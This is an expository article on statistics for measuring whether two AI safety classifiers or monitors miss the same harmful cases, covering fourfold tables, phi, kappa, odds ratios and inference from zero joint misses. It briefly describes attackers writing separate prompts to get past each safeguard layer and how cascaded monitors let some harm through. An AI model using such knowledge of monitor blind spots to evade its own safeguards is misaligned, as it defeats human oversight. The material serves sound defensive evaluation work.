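# Measuring dependence between the failures of two classifiers when joint failures are rare

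## Two classifiers, one set of harmful cases and four counts

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless so that the operator can block the harmful ones. Operators often run two classifiers on the same material and block anything that either one flags, so a harmful case gets through only when both miss it. How much safety the second classifier adds therefore depends on whether the two miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, which statisticians call dependence. Dependence is fairly easy to measure when joint failures are common, but good classifiers produce few of them, and a test on several hundred harmful cases may have none.

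### Why developers use two classifiers

An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers combine several safeguards because no single one catches everything, a strategy called defence in depth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the strategy as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", but somebody would have to measure whether the safeguards are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

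The choice of which classifiers to pair also depends on how much computation they need. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pair a text classifier with a linear probe. The text classifier is a small language model fine-tuned to judge a whole exchange between user and assistant. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. On roughly 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract information about weapons, a blend of the two scores let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone, and a blend of two text classifiers' scores improved less. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe's scores being less correlated with the text classifier's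 than two text classifiers' scores are with each other. This result is encouraging, but the correlations are across all the attempts, and two classifiers whose scores differ a good deal may still miss the same few cases.

Google DeepMind developed a similar pair of classifiers for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) back up a probe with a language model instructed to spot cyberattacks. Checking every request with a model about as capable as the one answering it could double the cost of the service. In their tests, using the language model on fewer than 10% of inputs and relying on the probe for the rest missed fewer attacks than using the language model alone.

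AI agents act through software tools and can delete a database in a single step. A common pair of classifiers for checking their actions is a layer of fixed rules and a language-model judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested such pairs on written descriptions of agents' actions, using 174 text patterns as the rules and four chat models as the judges.

Joint failures account for all the harm that gets through only when both classifiers see every case and either one can block it. Anthropic's production system is a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends the second classifier only what looks suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. An attack that the probe scores low enough never reaches the second classifier, so harm can get through that the second classifier would have caught. A developer with a cascade can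 still run both classifiers on every case in a test set, and should, to learn how the second classifier would have handled the cases that the probe didn't send on.

### The fourfold table

A miss is a harmful case that a classifier lets through (textbooks say "false negative"), and a joint miss is a harmful case that both classifiers let through. Run both on the same n harmful cases, and every case lands in one of four cells:

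| | Second misses | Second catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First misses** | a | b | a + b |
| **First catches** | c | d | c + d |
| **Total** | a + c | b + d | n |

Statisticians call this a fourfold table. The first classifier's miss rate is (a+b)/n, the second's is (a+c)/n, and the joint miss rate is a/n. Testing the classifiers separately would give the row and column totals but not the four counts, since many different values of a fit the same totals.

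The counts in the table require both classifiers to receive the same input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows that this condition is easy to break. If an attacker writes one prompt to get past the first classifier and a different prompt to get past the second, both attacks may succeed even though each classifier would have stopped the prompt that got past the other. Such an experiment yields two lists of successful attacks on the same topics, but none that count as joint misses in the table.

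The tester also has to decide what counts as a miss. Yang's judges could answer "review", which refers the action to a human. One judge did so on 47 of 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The right choice depends on whether a human is there to read the referrals.

The table should include only harmful cases. Suppose a tester has 400 harmful cases, of which the first classifier misses 20 and the second misses 16, with no case missed by both. The tester then adds 10,000 harmless cases that neither classifier flags. The first classifier now leaves unflagged 99.8% of the cases that the second leaves unflagged, but only 5.2% of the cases that the second flags. This strong apparent dependence arises entirely because both classifiers can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Pooling the cases also distorts a table of errors.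 The harmless cases all fall in the cell where both classifiers are right, and the number of joint errors expected by chance drops from 0.8 to 0.03 only because the tester added easy cases.

Another reason to count false alarms separately is that overlap between the two classifiers' errors reduces the number of harmless requests blocked but increases the number of harmful ones let through. A harmful request gets through only if both classifiers miss it, whereas a single flag is enough to block a harmless one. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together block 1.99% of them if their false alarms are independent, but only 1% if the false alarms coincide. Yang therefore counts misses on the 560 harmful actions and false alarms on 379 harmless ones, leaving out 180 borderline actions. Medical and veterinary statisticians also treat the two groups separately. The formulas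 in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on tests for a sheep disease, have one dependence term for infected animals and another for healthy ones.

The table has an outer limit too, since it can hold only the cases that somebody has recognised as harmful.

### What independence predicts

The joint miss rate always equals the first classifier's miss rate times the share of those missed cases that the second classifier misses as well. This follows from counting: a/n is (a+b)/n multiplied by a/(a+b). Independence is the special condition under which the second classifier does no worse, and no better, on the cases that the first one missed than on harmful cases in general. The share a/(a+b) is then just the second classifier's ordinary miss rate, (a+c)/n, and the product rule follows:

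joint miss rate = (a+b)/n × (a+c)/n

Multiplying by n turns the rate into a number of cases. The result is the expected joint misses, E:

E = (a+b)(a+c)/n

E is the average count that independent classifiers with these miss rates would produce over many test sets of the same size, so it need not be a whole number.

Under positive dependence, the second classifier does worse on the harmful cases that the first one missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical tests. Among patients whom the first test cleared, the second test detects a smaller share of those who have the disease than it usually would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code that multiplies the miss rates of up to five layers, then warns that the layers may not be independent, as this calculation assumes. Its example is text in Telugu,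 an Indian language, transliterated into another script. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can parse the text, the output filter won't catch what the input filter missed, so multiplying miss rates from English tests gives the wrong leak rate for a system in India.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.25%, or 25 of every 10,000 harmful cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, the joint miss rate is 5%, or 500 of every 10,000, and the second classifier adds nothing. If their misses never overlap, at least one classifier catches every case. A developer who knows only that each classifier catches 95% of harmful cases therefore cannot tell a very good pair from a redundant one. When the miss rates differ, the joint miss rate can be no higher than the lower of the two, because the pair misses only cases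 that the better classifier also misses.

Yang's measurements show both kinds of pair in one data set. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and two of the judges missed 10.5% each. Those rates work out at 75, 59 and 59 cases, from which the rest of the tables follows:

| Pair | a | b | c | d | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 | 7.9 |
| Two judges | 29 | 30 | 30 | 471 | 6.2 |

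The judge missed 7 of the 75 actions that the rules had missed, or 9%, close to its usual rate. The second judge missed 29 of the 59 that the first judge had missed, or 49%. Multiplying the two miss rates would have estimated the joint miss rate well for the first pair but understated it nearly fivefold for the second. Even the first result does not justify multiplying in general, because Yang used a fixed collection of actions and no attacker adapted to the classifiers.

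*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing with far fewer cases, using patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer, and the first test found nine. If the second test had the same 10% miss rate and missed independently, the two together should find 99% of cancers. They found 90%, because the second test also missed the one patient the first had missed. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the two tests together did better than they would have if their errors were independent, with 86.4% of patients testing negative both times instead of the expected 81.1%.

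The result for the cancers depends entirely on one patient, so a confidence interval is useful here. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Fanshawe and colleagues give intervals of 59.6% to 98.2% for the observed 90%, and 64.3% to 99.5% for the predicted 99%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely. Ten cancers are too few to establish that a repeat of the same test fails on the same patients, though this is quite believable.

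### Two tables without a joint miss

Two invented tables, each with 400 harmful cases, will serve as the running examples.

| | a | b | c | d | Miss rates | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 0 | 20 | 16 | 364 | 5% and 4% | 0.8 |
| **Table B** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 388 | 1.5% and 1.5% | 0.09 |

E is 20 × 16 / 400 = 0.8 for Table A and 6 × 6 / 400 = 0.09 for Table B. The classifiers in Table B are clearly better, but no case got past both classifiers in either table.

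The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed counts if that hypothesis is true. If a classifier's true miss rate is 1.5%, the probability of exactly 6 misses in 400 cases is about 16%; if the true rate is 3%, it is about 2.5%. The 6 misses in Table B therefore favour the lower rate without excluding the higher one. Bias is the difference between a method's average result over many samples and the true value. A developer who estimates the second classifier's miss rate only from cases that the first one passed on will usually get a biased estimate, as Fanshawe and colleagues note for tests in sequence. More data of the same kind will not remove the bias.

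The observed joint miss rate is 0% in both Table A and Table B, but 400 cases are too few to conclude that either pair would catch every harmful case. Comparing the joint counts with E does not help much either. The count is 0.8 below E in Table A and less than 0.1 below it in Table B, and because counts are whole numbers, independent classifiers would often produce a zero too. The odds ratio, the usual measure of dependence in a fourfold table, is zero for both tables, so it cannot distinguish them.

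Both tables give little evidence about whether the classifiers fail together, but Table B gives less because its classifiers miss fewer cases. Suppose joint misses were ten times as common as independence predicts. With Table A's miss rates, 400 cases would then contain 8 joint misses on average, and finding none would be surprising. With Table B's miss rates, the average would be 0.9, and finding none would be unremarkable.

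People who measure real safeguards run into this regularly. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main experiment on a weakly protected language model because, against a more robust one, several safeguards almost never let an attack succeed, which makes the usual statistics undefined. In one of Yang's three collections, which has 129 harmful actions, the rule layer missed 8 and all four judges caught all 8. The count of joint failures is therefore zero for every pair of rule layer and judge, and Yang reports only a bound for those pairs.

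## Measures of failing together more often than chance

Dividing a by E is the simplest way to see whether two classifiers fail together more often than chance, but researchers use at least seven other measures, all computed from the same four counts. Some describe how many failures the two classifiers share, which can be high even for an independent pair if both have high miss rates. The others measure association, which is whether the classifiers share more failures than their miss rates predict.

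| Measure | Formula | Range | Value under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | a/n | 0 to 1 | product of the miss rates |
| Conditional miss rate | a/(a+b) | 0 to 1 | second classifier's miss rate |
| Jaccard overlap | a/(a+b+c) | 0 to 1 | varies with the miss rates |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | a/E | 0 upwards | 1 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad−bc)/√[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] | −1 to 1 | 0 |
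| Cohen's kappa | 2(ad−bc)/[(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)] | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | (ad−bc)/(ad+bc) | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | ad/(bc) | 0 upwards | 1 |

### How many failures the classifiers share

The double-fault rate is another name for the joint miss rate, which is what an operator ultimately cares about, but it doesn't measure dependence. A rate of 1% could come from two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of cases, or from two that each miss 1% and always miss the same ones. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) gives the range of the double-fault rate as 0 to 1, but with Table B's miss rates it can't exceed 1.5%.

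The name "diversity measure" comes from research on ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that vote on an answer. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures of how differently the members of an ensemble err, including Q, phi and the double-fault rate. They wanted to know which measure would help build accurate ensembles, but ended up doubting that any of them helps much on real problems.

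They distinguish phi and Q, which keep the same value if every miss becomes a catch and every catch a miss, from the double-fault rate, which does not. This matters a great deal for safety classifiers. Yang's two judges both missed the same 29 harmful actions and both caught the same 471. If those two numbers were swapped, phi would still be 0.43, but the pair would let through 84% of the harmful actions. In a related comparison, Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures on two benchmark data sets. Only the double-fault rate and a measure of how unevenly the errors fall across cases correlated reasonably well with the ensemble's accuracy, under two of the methods for combining votes. This didn't surprise them, since both measures already depend partly on accuracy.

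The conditional miss rate is the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. It is probably the easiest measure to explain to an operator, but its value depends on which classifier comes first. Yang's judge missed 9% of what the rule layer missed, while the rule layer missed 12% of what the judge missed.

Jaccard overlap is the share of cases missed by both classifiers among those missed by at least one. It treats the two classifiers alike and leaves out d, so a large number of easy cases cannot dilute it. However, it is hard to interpret on its own because the overlap expected by chance depends on the miss rates. If two independent classifiers both have miss rate p, their overlap is p/(2−p), which is 0.33 when each misses half of the cases and 0.008 when each misses 1.5%. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore well below chance for the first pair, but about thirteen times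 chance for a pair as good as the one in Table B.

### Whether they share more than chance predicts

The observed-to-expected ratio a/E corrects for this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls it the coincident-failure ratio and proposes it for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check that software. The ratio equals the conditional miss rate divided by the second classifier's ordinary miss rate. A value of 3 means the second classifier is three times as likely to miss a case that the first one missed as to miss a harmful case in general. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the higher miss rate, so it is at most 2 for two classifiers that each miss half of the cases, but it could reach 67 for the pair in Table B.

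Cohen's kappa starts from agreement. Two classifiers agree when both miss or both catch, which happens in (a+d)/n of cases, and kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. The correction is essential. In Table B the classifiers agree on 97% of cases, and independence predicts 97.05%. Kappa equals phi when the two miss rates are equal. (The pairwise kappa that Kuncheva and Whitaker print has a slightly different denominator, and it matches Cohen's only in that same case.)

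The odds ratio (OR) is the odds that the second classifier misses a case when the first has missed it, divided by the odds when the first has caught it. Yule's Q contains the same information on a scale from −1 to 1, because Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1) = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). If the classifiers never miss the same case (a = 0) but each misses some that the other catches (b and c are not 0), Q is −1 whatever the other counts are.

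| | Yang's two judges | Yang's rule layer and judge | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | 5.2% | 1.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional miss rate | 49% | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| a/E | 4.7 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.43 | −0.015 | −0.047 | −0.015 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | −0.015 | −0.047 | −0.015 |
| Yule's Q | 0.88 | −0.08 | −1 | −1 |
| Odds ratio | 15.2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

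Tables A and B do not justify concluding from phi alone that the classifiers are practically uncorrelated, or from Q alone that they never miss the same case. Q reaches its extreme in Table B because there are no joint misses, but only 0.09 would be expected under independence. Phi is close to zero there for a different reason.

### The largest and smallest phi that the miss rates allow

Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and p₁₂ for the joint miss rate. Dividing every count in the formula by n gives

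phi = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

With the miss rates fixed, only p₁₂ can vary, and phi rises in a straight line with it. The limits of phi therefore lie at the limits of p₁₂. The joint miss rate can be no higher than the lower miss rate; call that one p₁. It can be as low as zero, provided that the two miss rates add up to no more than 1. Putting these two values into the formula and simplifying gives

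largest phi = √[p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))]

smallest phi = −√[p₁p₂ / ((1−p₁)(1−p₂))]

Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Its minimum also depends on the miss rates, and for classifiers that rarely miss, it is barely below 0. Phi must lie between −0.047 and 0.89 with Table A's miss rates, and between −0.015 and 1 with Table B's.

Table B's phi of −0.015 is thus the lowest value that its miss rates permit. It is also the possible value closest to zero, since a single joint miss, with the same miss totals, would have raised phi to 0.15. This phi shows only that a was zero, so a developer can't conclude from it that the classifiers are close to independent. Yang's rule layer and judge have the same phi, but their miss rates would have allowed values as low as −0.13, so their near-zero phi does suggest that the misses in that collection were close to independent.

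Small positive values mislead in the opposite direction. Rearranging the formula for phi gives

a/E = 1 + phi × √[(1−p₁)(1−p₂) / (p₁p₂)]

Suppose phi is 0.1, which many readers would call a weak correlation. If both classifiers miss half of the cases, joint misses are 1.1 times as common as independence predicts. The factor is 2.9 if both miss 5%, and 7.6 if both miss 1.5%. If two classifiers had the miss rates in Table B and their joint misses were ten times as common as independence predicts, phi would be only 0.14.

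Some researchers prefer phi because it fits a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The average phi between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing 9 by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives about 2.2 effective votes. Kohli argues that phi isolates the dependence between errors, while kappa mixes it with how common errors are. The formula does require phi, but the limits derived above show that phi also depends on the error rates.

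The formula also measures how much the average of several votes varies. For two classifiers with Table B's miss rates and ten times as many joint misses as expected under independence, it gives 1.8 effective votes out of 2, which looks nearly ideal. A better measure for a pair of safety classifiers would be the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports both measures for judges that choose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Ten other judges, built from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.18 on the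 same 400 pairs of responses. Because these judges were wrong 37% of the time, the rearranged formula gives a joint error rate only about 1.3 times the independent rate. The two groups differ much more in this ratio than in correlation, mostly because the frontier judges have a lower error rate.

### A real table with 27 joint errors

*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) tabulates the results of two very different classifiers, which each judged whether 720 replies showed a behaviour such as sycophancy. One is a small, 146-million-parameter model built to audit other models' behaviour, and the other is a frontier language model acting as a judge. Both were right on 484 replies, only the auditor on 39, only the judge on 170, and neither on 27.

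With the auditor as the first classifier, a = 27, b = 170, c = 39 and d = 484. The auditor made 197 errors and the judge 66, so E = 197 × 66 / 720 = 18.1 and a/E is 1.5. The odds ratio is 27 × 484 / (170 × 39) = 1.97. Phi is 0.097, and with these error totals it could range from −0.19 to 0.52. All three measures indicate mild positive dependence. Shin interprets the odds ratio and phi the same way.

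Shin also reports a McNemar test, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰. The test compares b with c, without using a or d, to determine whether the two instruments have the same error rate. The tiny p-value confirms that the auditor errs more often than the judge, but it is not evidence about whether their errors are dependent, although people sometimes read it that way.

The 720 replies include 495 that did not show the behaviour, so the table mixes misses with false alarms. The error rates that Shin gives for rules combining the two instruments are enough to separate them:

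| | a | b | c | d | E | a/E | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 720 replies | 27 | 170 | 39 | 484 | 18.1 | 1.50 | 0.097 | 1.97 |
| 225 that showed the behaviour | 27 | 47 | 37 | 114 | 21.0 | 1.28 | 0.125 | 1.77 |
| 495 that did not | 0 | 123 | 2 | 370 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.037 | 0 |

All 27 joint errors are misses. Restricting the table to replies that showed the behaviour lowers a/E and the odds ratio but raises phi, so the direction of the change depends on the measure. Among those 225 replies, an approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.97 to 3.2, which just includes 1, the value under independence. The labels are also uncertain, because a single automatic judge decided which replies showed the behaviour.

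### An experiment in which the measures disagreed

Measures can also rank two pairs in opposite orders, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in a preprint, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave AI agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and used fixed code to decide whether each agent had obeyed its rules. The first agent, which always ran Mistral Small, handed its work to a second, which ran Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a model from a different company (Gemma 3 12B). They preregistered the design and ran 6,000 tasks under each condition. In the table, *a* is the number of tasks on which both agents failed.

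| Second agent | a | b | c | d | Failure rates | Jaccard | Phi | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 39% and 37% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 6.66 |
| Same company | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 39% and 51% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 4.88 |
| Different company | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 38% and 37% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 4.67 |

(The logarithm of the odds ratio is 0 under independence and positive when failures tend to coincide.)

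Every measure ranks the pair running the same model as the most dependent, but the measures disagree about the other two pairs. Jaccard overlap and phi rank the agents from different companies as more dependent than the agents from the same company, and the log odds ratio reverses that order. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the failure rates. Ministral 8B, a weaker model, failed on 51% of tasks and the first agent on only 39%, so the first agent could not have shared many of Ministral 8B's failures.

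The same-company pair could not have scored higher than the different-company pair on Jaccard overlap or phi, given how often each of its agents failed. Its first agent failed 2,355 times and its second 3,046 times. Even if the second agent had failed every time the first did, Jaccard overlap would have been 2,355/3,046, or 0.77, below the different-company pair's 0.79. Phi could have been at most 0.79, below the other pair's 0.82. The same-company pair had 97% of the joint failures that its failure rates allowed, compared with 90% for the different-company pair.

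The difference in Jaccard overlap is larger than chance would readily explain, with a 95% interval from −0.081 to −0.037. The interval for the difference in log odds ratio runs from −0.09 to 0.55, so the two pairs may be equally dependent by that measure, and the order it gives can't be taken as the true one. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that agents from different companies would share fewer failures, but report that this part of their prediction failed. The handoff may also have added to the dependence in all three conditions, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also found strong dependence in two other arrangements without a handoff.

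### The case for and against the odds ratio

The main advantage of the odds ratio is that its range does not depend on the miss rates. With the miss totals fixed, raising a from its lowest possible value to its highest takes the odds ratio from zero to infinity, though whole counts allow only some of the values in between. The tetrachoric correlation also avoids phi's limits, but it does so by assuming a normally distributed score behind each classifier's verdict.

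The odds ratio also stays the same when a tester collects extra cases from one row or column of the table, which is useful because misses are rare and a tester may want more of them. Suppose a tester of Yang's two judges sampled the first judge's misses ten times as heavily, and the second judge missed the same share of them as before. Then a would be 290 instead of 29 and b would be 300 instead of 30. The odds ratio would still be 15.2, because the factor of ten cancels. Phi would rise from 0.43 to 0.47 and Jaccard overlap from 0.33 to 0.47, while a/E would fall from 4.7 to 1.7. This assumes the extra misses are a random sample of the first judge's misses. A red team that keeps finding variants of one attack would not supply such a sample, and then the odds ratio would change as well.

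The main objection to the odds ratio is that few people can translate it into a risk. Yang's second judge missed 49% of the actions that the first had missed and 6% of those that the first had caught. The first rate is about eight times the second, but the odds ratio is 15. The odds ratio also does not determine how much harm gets through. An odds ratio of 13.5 implies a joint miss rate of about 0.2% if both classifiers miss 1.5% of cases, and about 1.7% if both miss 5%. An operator therefore needs either the odds ratio and both classifiers' miss rates, or the joint miss rate itself.

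A more serious problem for good classifiers is that one or two cases can change the odds ratio greatly. With Table B's totals held at six misses each, one joint miss would raise the odds ratio from 0 to 15.6, and a second would raise it to 49. In Table A, where misses are more common, the first joint miss would give an odds ratio of only 1.3.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this instability when they repeated the handoff experiment with two much stronger first agents, one from Meta and one from xAI. Jaccard overlap was 0.10 and 0.29, far below the 0.79 for the different-company pair in the main experiment, while the log odds ratios were 5.3 and 7.3, above that pair's 4.67. They present this as further evidence that the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. But the published rates imply that Meta's agent failed only once in 635 tasks and xAI's 33 times in 1,901, and that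 the second agent also failed every time. In both tables, then, b (the number of tasks where only the first agent failed) is zero and the odds ratio is infinite. The reported values are finite only because the analysis adds 0.5 to each cell. Their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty because they come from resampling the same tasks, none of which is a case where the first agent failed alone.

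The odds ratio is still the better choice for comparing pairs of classifiers with different miss rates, when all four cells have reasonably large counts. The conditional miss rate or a/E is easier to use for judging how much a second classifier helps. Readers can compute any of these measures if the tester publishes the four counts.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Much of the recent evidence on shared errors comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions, where a model can choose among several wrong answers. The measures used there are of something somewhat different from how much more often than chance two models fail together.

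*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, a measure that other researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model was right or wrong. Goel and colleagues object that it gives a perfect score of 1 to two models that are always wrong but never in the same way. Their measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it separates a model that barely prefers an answer from one that is nearly certain of it. The agreement expected by chance is calculated for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

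"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA to 130 language models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take only the questions both models got wrong and count how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they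 came from different companies.

A safety classifier can miss a harmful case only by labeling it harmless. Two classifiers that miss the same case have therefore given the same wrong answer, so the measure that Kim and colleagues use, how often two models agree when both are wrong, would be 100% for every pair. It doesn't measure how many joint errors there are, which is the open question for safety classifiers. Having several categories of harm changes little, because a request about explosives that is labeled hate speech still counts as caught if the operator blocks it. CAPA also applies here, but Goel and colleagues prove that it reduces to error consistency when there are two possible labels and no probabilities.

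Two models could choose the same wrong answer every time they both err, but still err together no more often than chance. The leaderboard results are therefore a reason to suspect that classifiers built from language models share misses, but they don't show how large the effect is. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested are closer to such classifiers, because each chose between two responses and could be wrong in only one way. However, their frontier judges erred on about 8% of cases, roughly five times the miss rate in Table B.

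## What a count of zero does and does not show

A true odds ratio of 0 would mean that the second classifier never misses a case that the first one missed, which is the best possible result for an operator. In Tables A and B the estimate is 0 only because one cell is empty, and that cell will often be empty in a small sample whatever the true odds ratio is.

### The arithmetic with an empty cell

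To attach a margin of error to an odds ratio, statisticians usually take its logarithm, because on that scale odds ratios of 10 and 1/10 are equally far from independence. The logarithm equals ln a + ln d − ln b − ln c. As a approaches 0, ln a falls without limit, so the estimate is minus infinity. The usual standard error is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

and its first term is now 1/0, which is undefined.

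Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, examine the same problem in medical studies where one group has no events. If the empty count is treated as a number shrinking towards 0, the lower end of the usual 95% interval goes to 0 and the upper end to infinity, so the interval excludes nothing. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases, instead gives an interval of zero width. If the data contain no joint miss, no resample can contain one, so every resample gives an odds ratio of 0.

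The likelihood makes it clearer what the data can and cannot distinguish. For a range of true odds ratios, this table gives the probability of no joint miss, with each classifier's total misses held fixed:

| True odds ratio | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 44% |
| 3 | 10% | 77% |
| 1 (independence) | 43% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

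An empty cell becomes more likely as the odds ratio falls, so the best-fitting odds ratio is 0, but it fits only slightly better than many other values. In Table B the empty cell is 1.1 times as probable under an odds ratio of 0 as under independence, and in Table A it is 2.3 times as probable. The empty cell is stronger evidence against large odds ratios, at least in Table A, where an odds ratio of 10 would almost never leave the cell empty. In Table B it would do so 44% of the time.

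Software output can hide a count of zero. If two classifiers never miss together and a developer fits a logistic regression to predict the second's misses from the first's, the likelihood keeps rising slightly as the coefficient becomes more negative. The estimate then depends on the program's stopping settings. Statisticians call this situation separation. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated small data sets, some of them separated, with a true coefficient of 1.4. Raising the maximum number of iterations from 25 to 50 changed the average error from 0.86 to 41, because many more of the fits to separated data then counted as finished and stayed in the average. A huge coefficient with a huge standard error is therefore a sign of an empty cell, and its exact size reflects only the stopping settings.

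The other quantities in Table A can still be estimated, including the miss rates, which are still 5% and 4%, with ordinary margins of error. In larger tables, such as those for three or more classifiers, it is harder to tell which quantities can still be estimated when some counts are zero. *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (Sharifi Far, Papathomas and King, 2019) gives a method for working this out before fitting a model.

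### Sampling zeros and impossible events

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2007) distinguish two reasons for an empty cell. A fixed zero occurs when the event has zero probability. For example, in a table comparing colas, the cells that pair a cola with itself must be empty. A sampling zero occurs when the event is possible but does not occur in the sample.

A joint miss would be impossible if one filter blocked every message containing a link and the other blocked every message without one, though together they would also block every harmless message. Training two classifiers on examples doesn't guarantee that they will never miss the same message, so a developer should treat a count of zero joint misses as a sampling zero, meaning that joint misses are possible but none appeared in the sample. The table looks the same in either case, so only knowledge of how the classifiers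 work can establish that a joint miss is impossible.

None of 300 attacks got past a stack of seven safeguards on the better protected of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two language models. They report this as a search that found no successful attack within its budget, "not as a measured zero". The count still puts an upper bound on the attack success rate, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) advises calculating that bound from the exact binomial distribution.

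### How often independent classifiers produce a zero

The probability of a zero under independence takes only a few lines to derive. In Table A the first classifier missed 20 of the 400 cases and caught 380. If the second classifier's misses have nothing to do with the first's, its 16 misses are like 16 cases drawn at random from the 400. The first draw avoids the 20 with probability 380/400. If it does, 379 of the remaining 399 cases are safe, and so on:

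P(a = 0) = 380/400 × 379/399 × … × 365/385 = 0.433

For Table B the product has six factors:

P(a = 0) = 394/400 × 393/399 × … × 389/395 = 0.913

When both miss rates are small, exp(−E) is a good approximation to the probability of no joint error. Every factor for Table A is close to 1 − 0.05, which is close to exp(−0.05), and multiplying 16 of them gives exp(−0.8) = 0.449. For Table B, exp(−0.09) is 0.914. The approximation is worse when one classifier errs often. On Shin's 495 replies that did not show the behaviour, the auditor made 123 errors and the judge made 2, so exp(−E) is 0.61, but the exact probability is 0.56.

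Classifiers that fail independently would produce zero joint failures 43% of the time in Table A and 91% of the time in Table B. So neither table is evidence of complementary failures, where the second classifier does better than usual on the cases the first one missed. No other count would have been evidence of them either, because zero is the lowest possible count.

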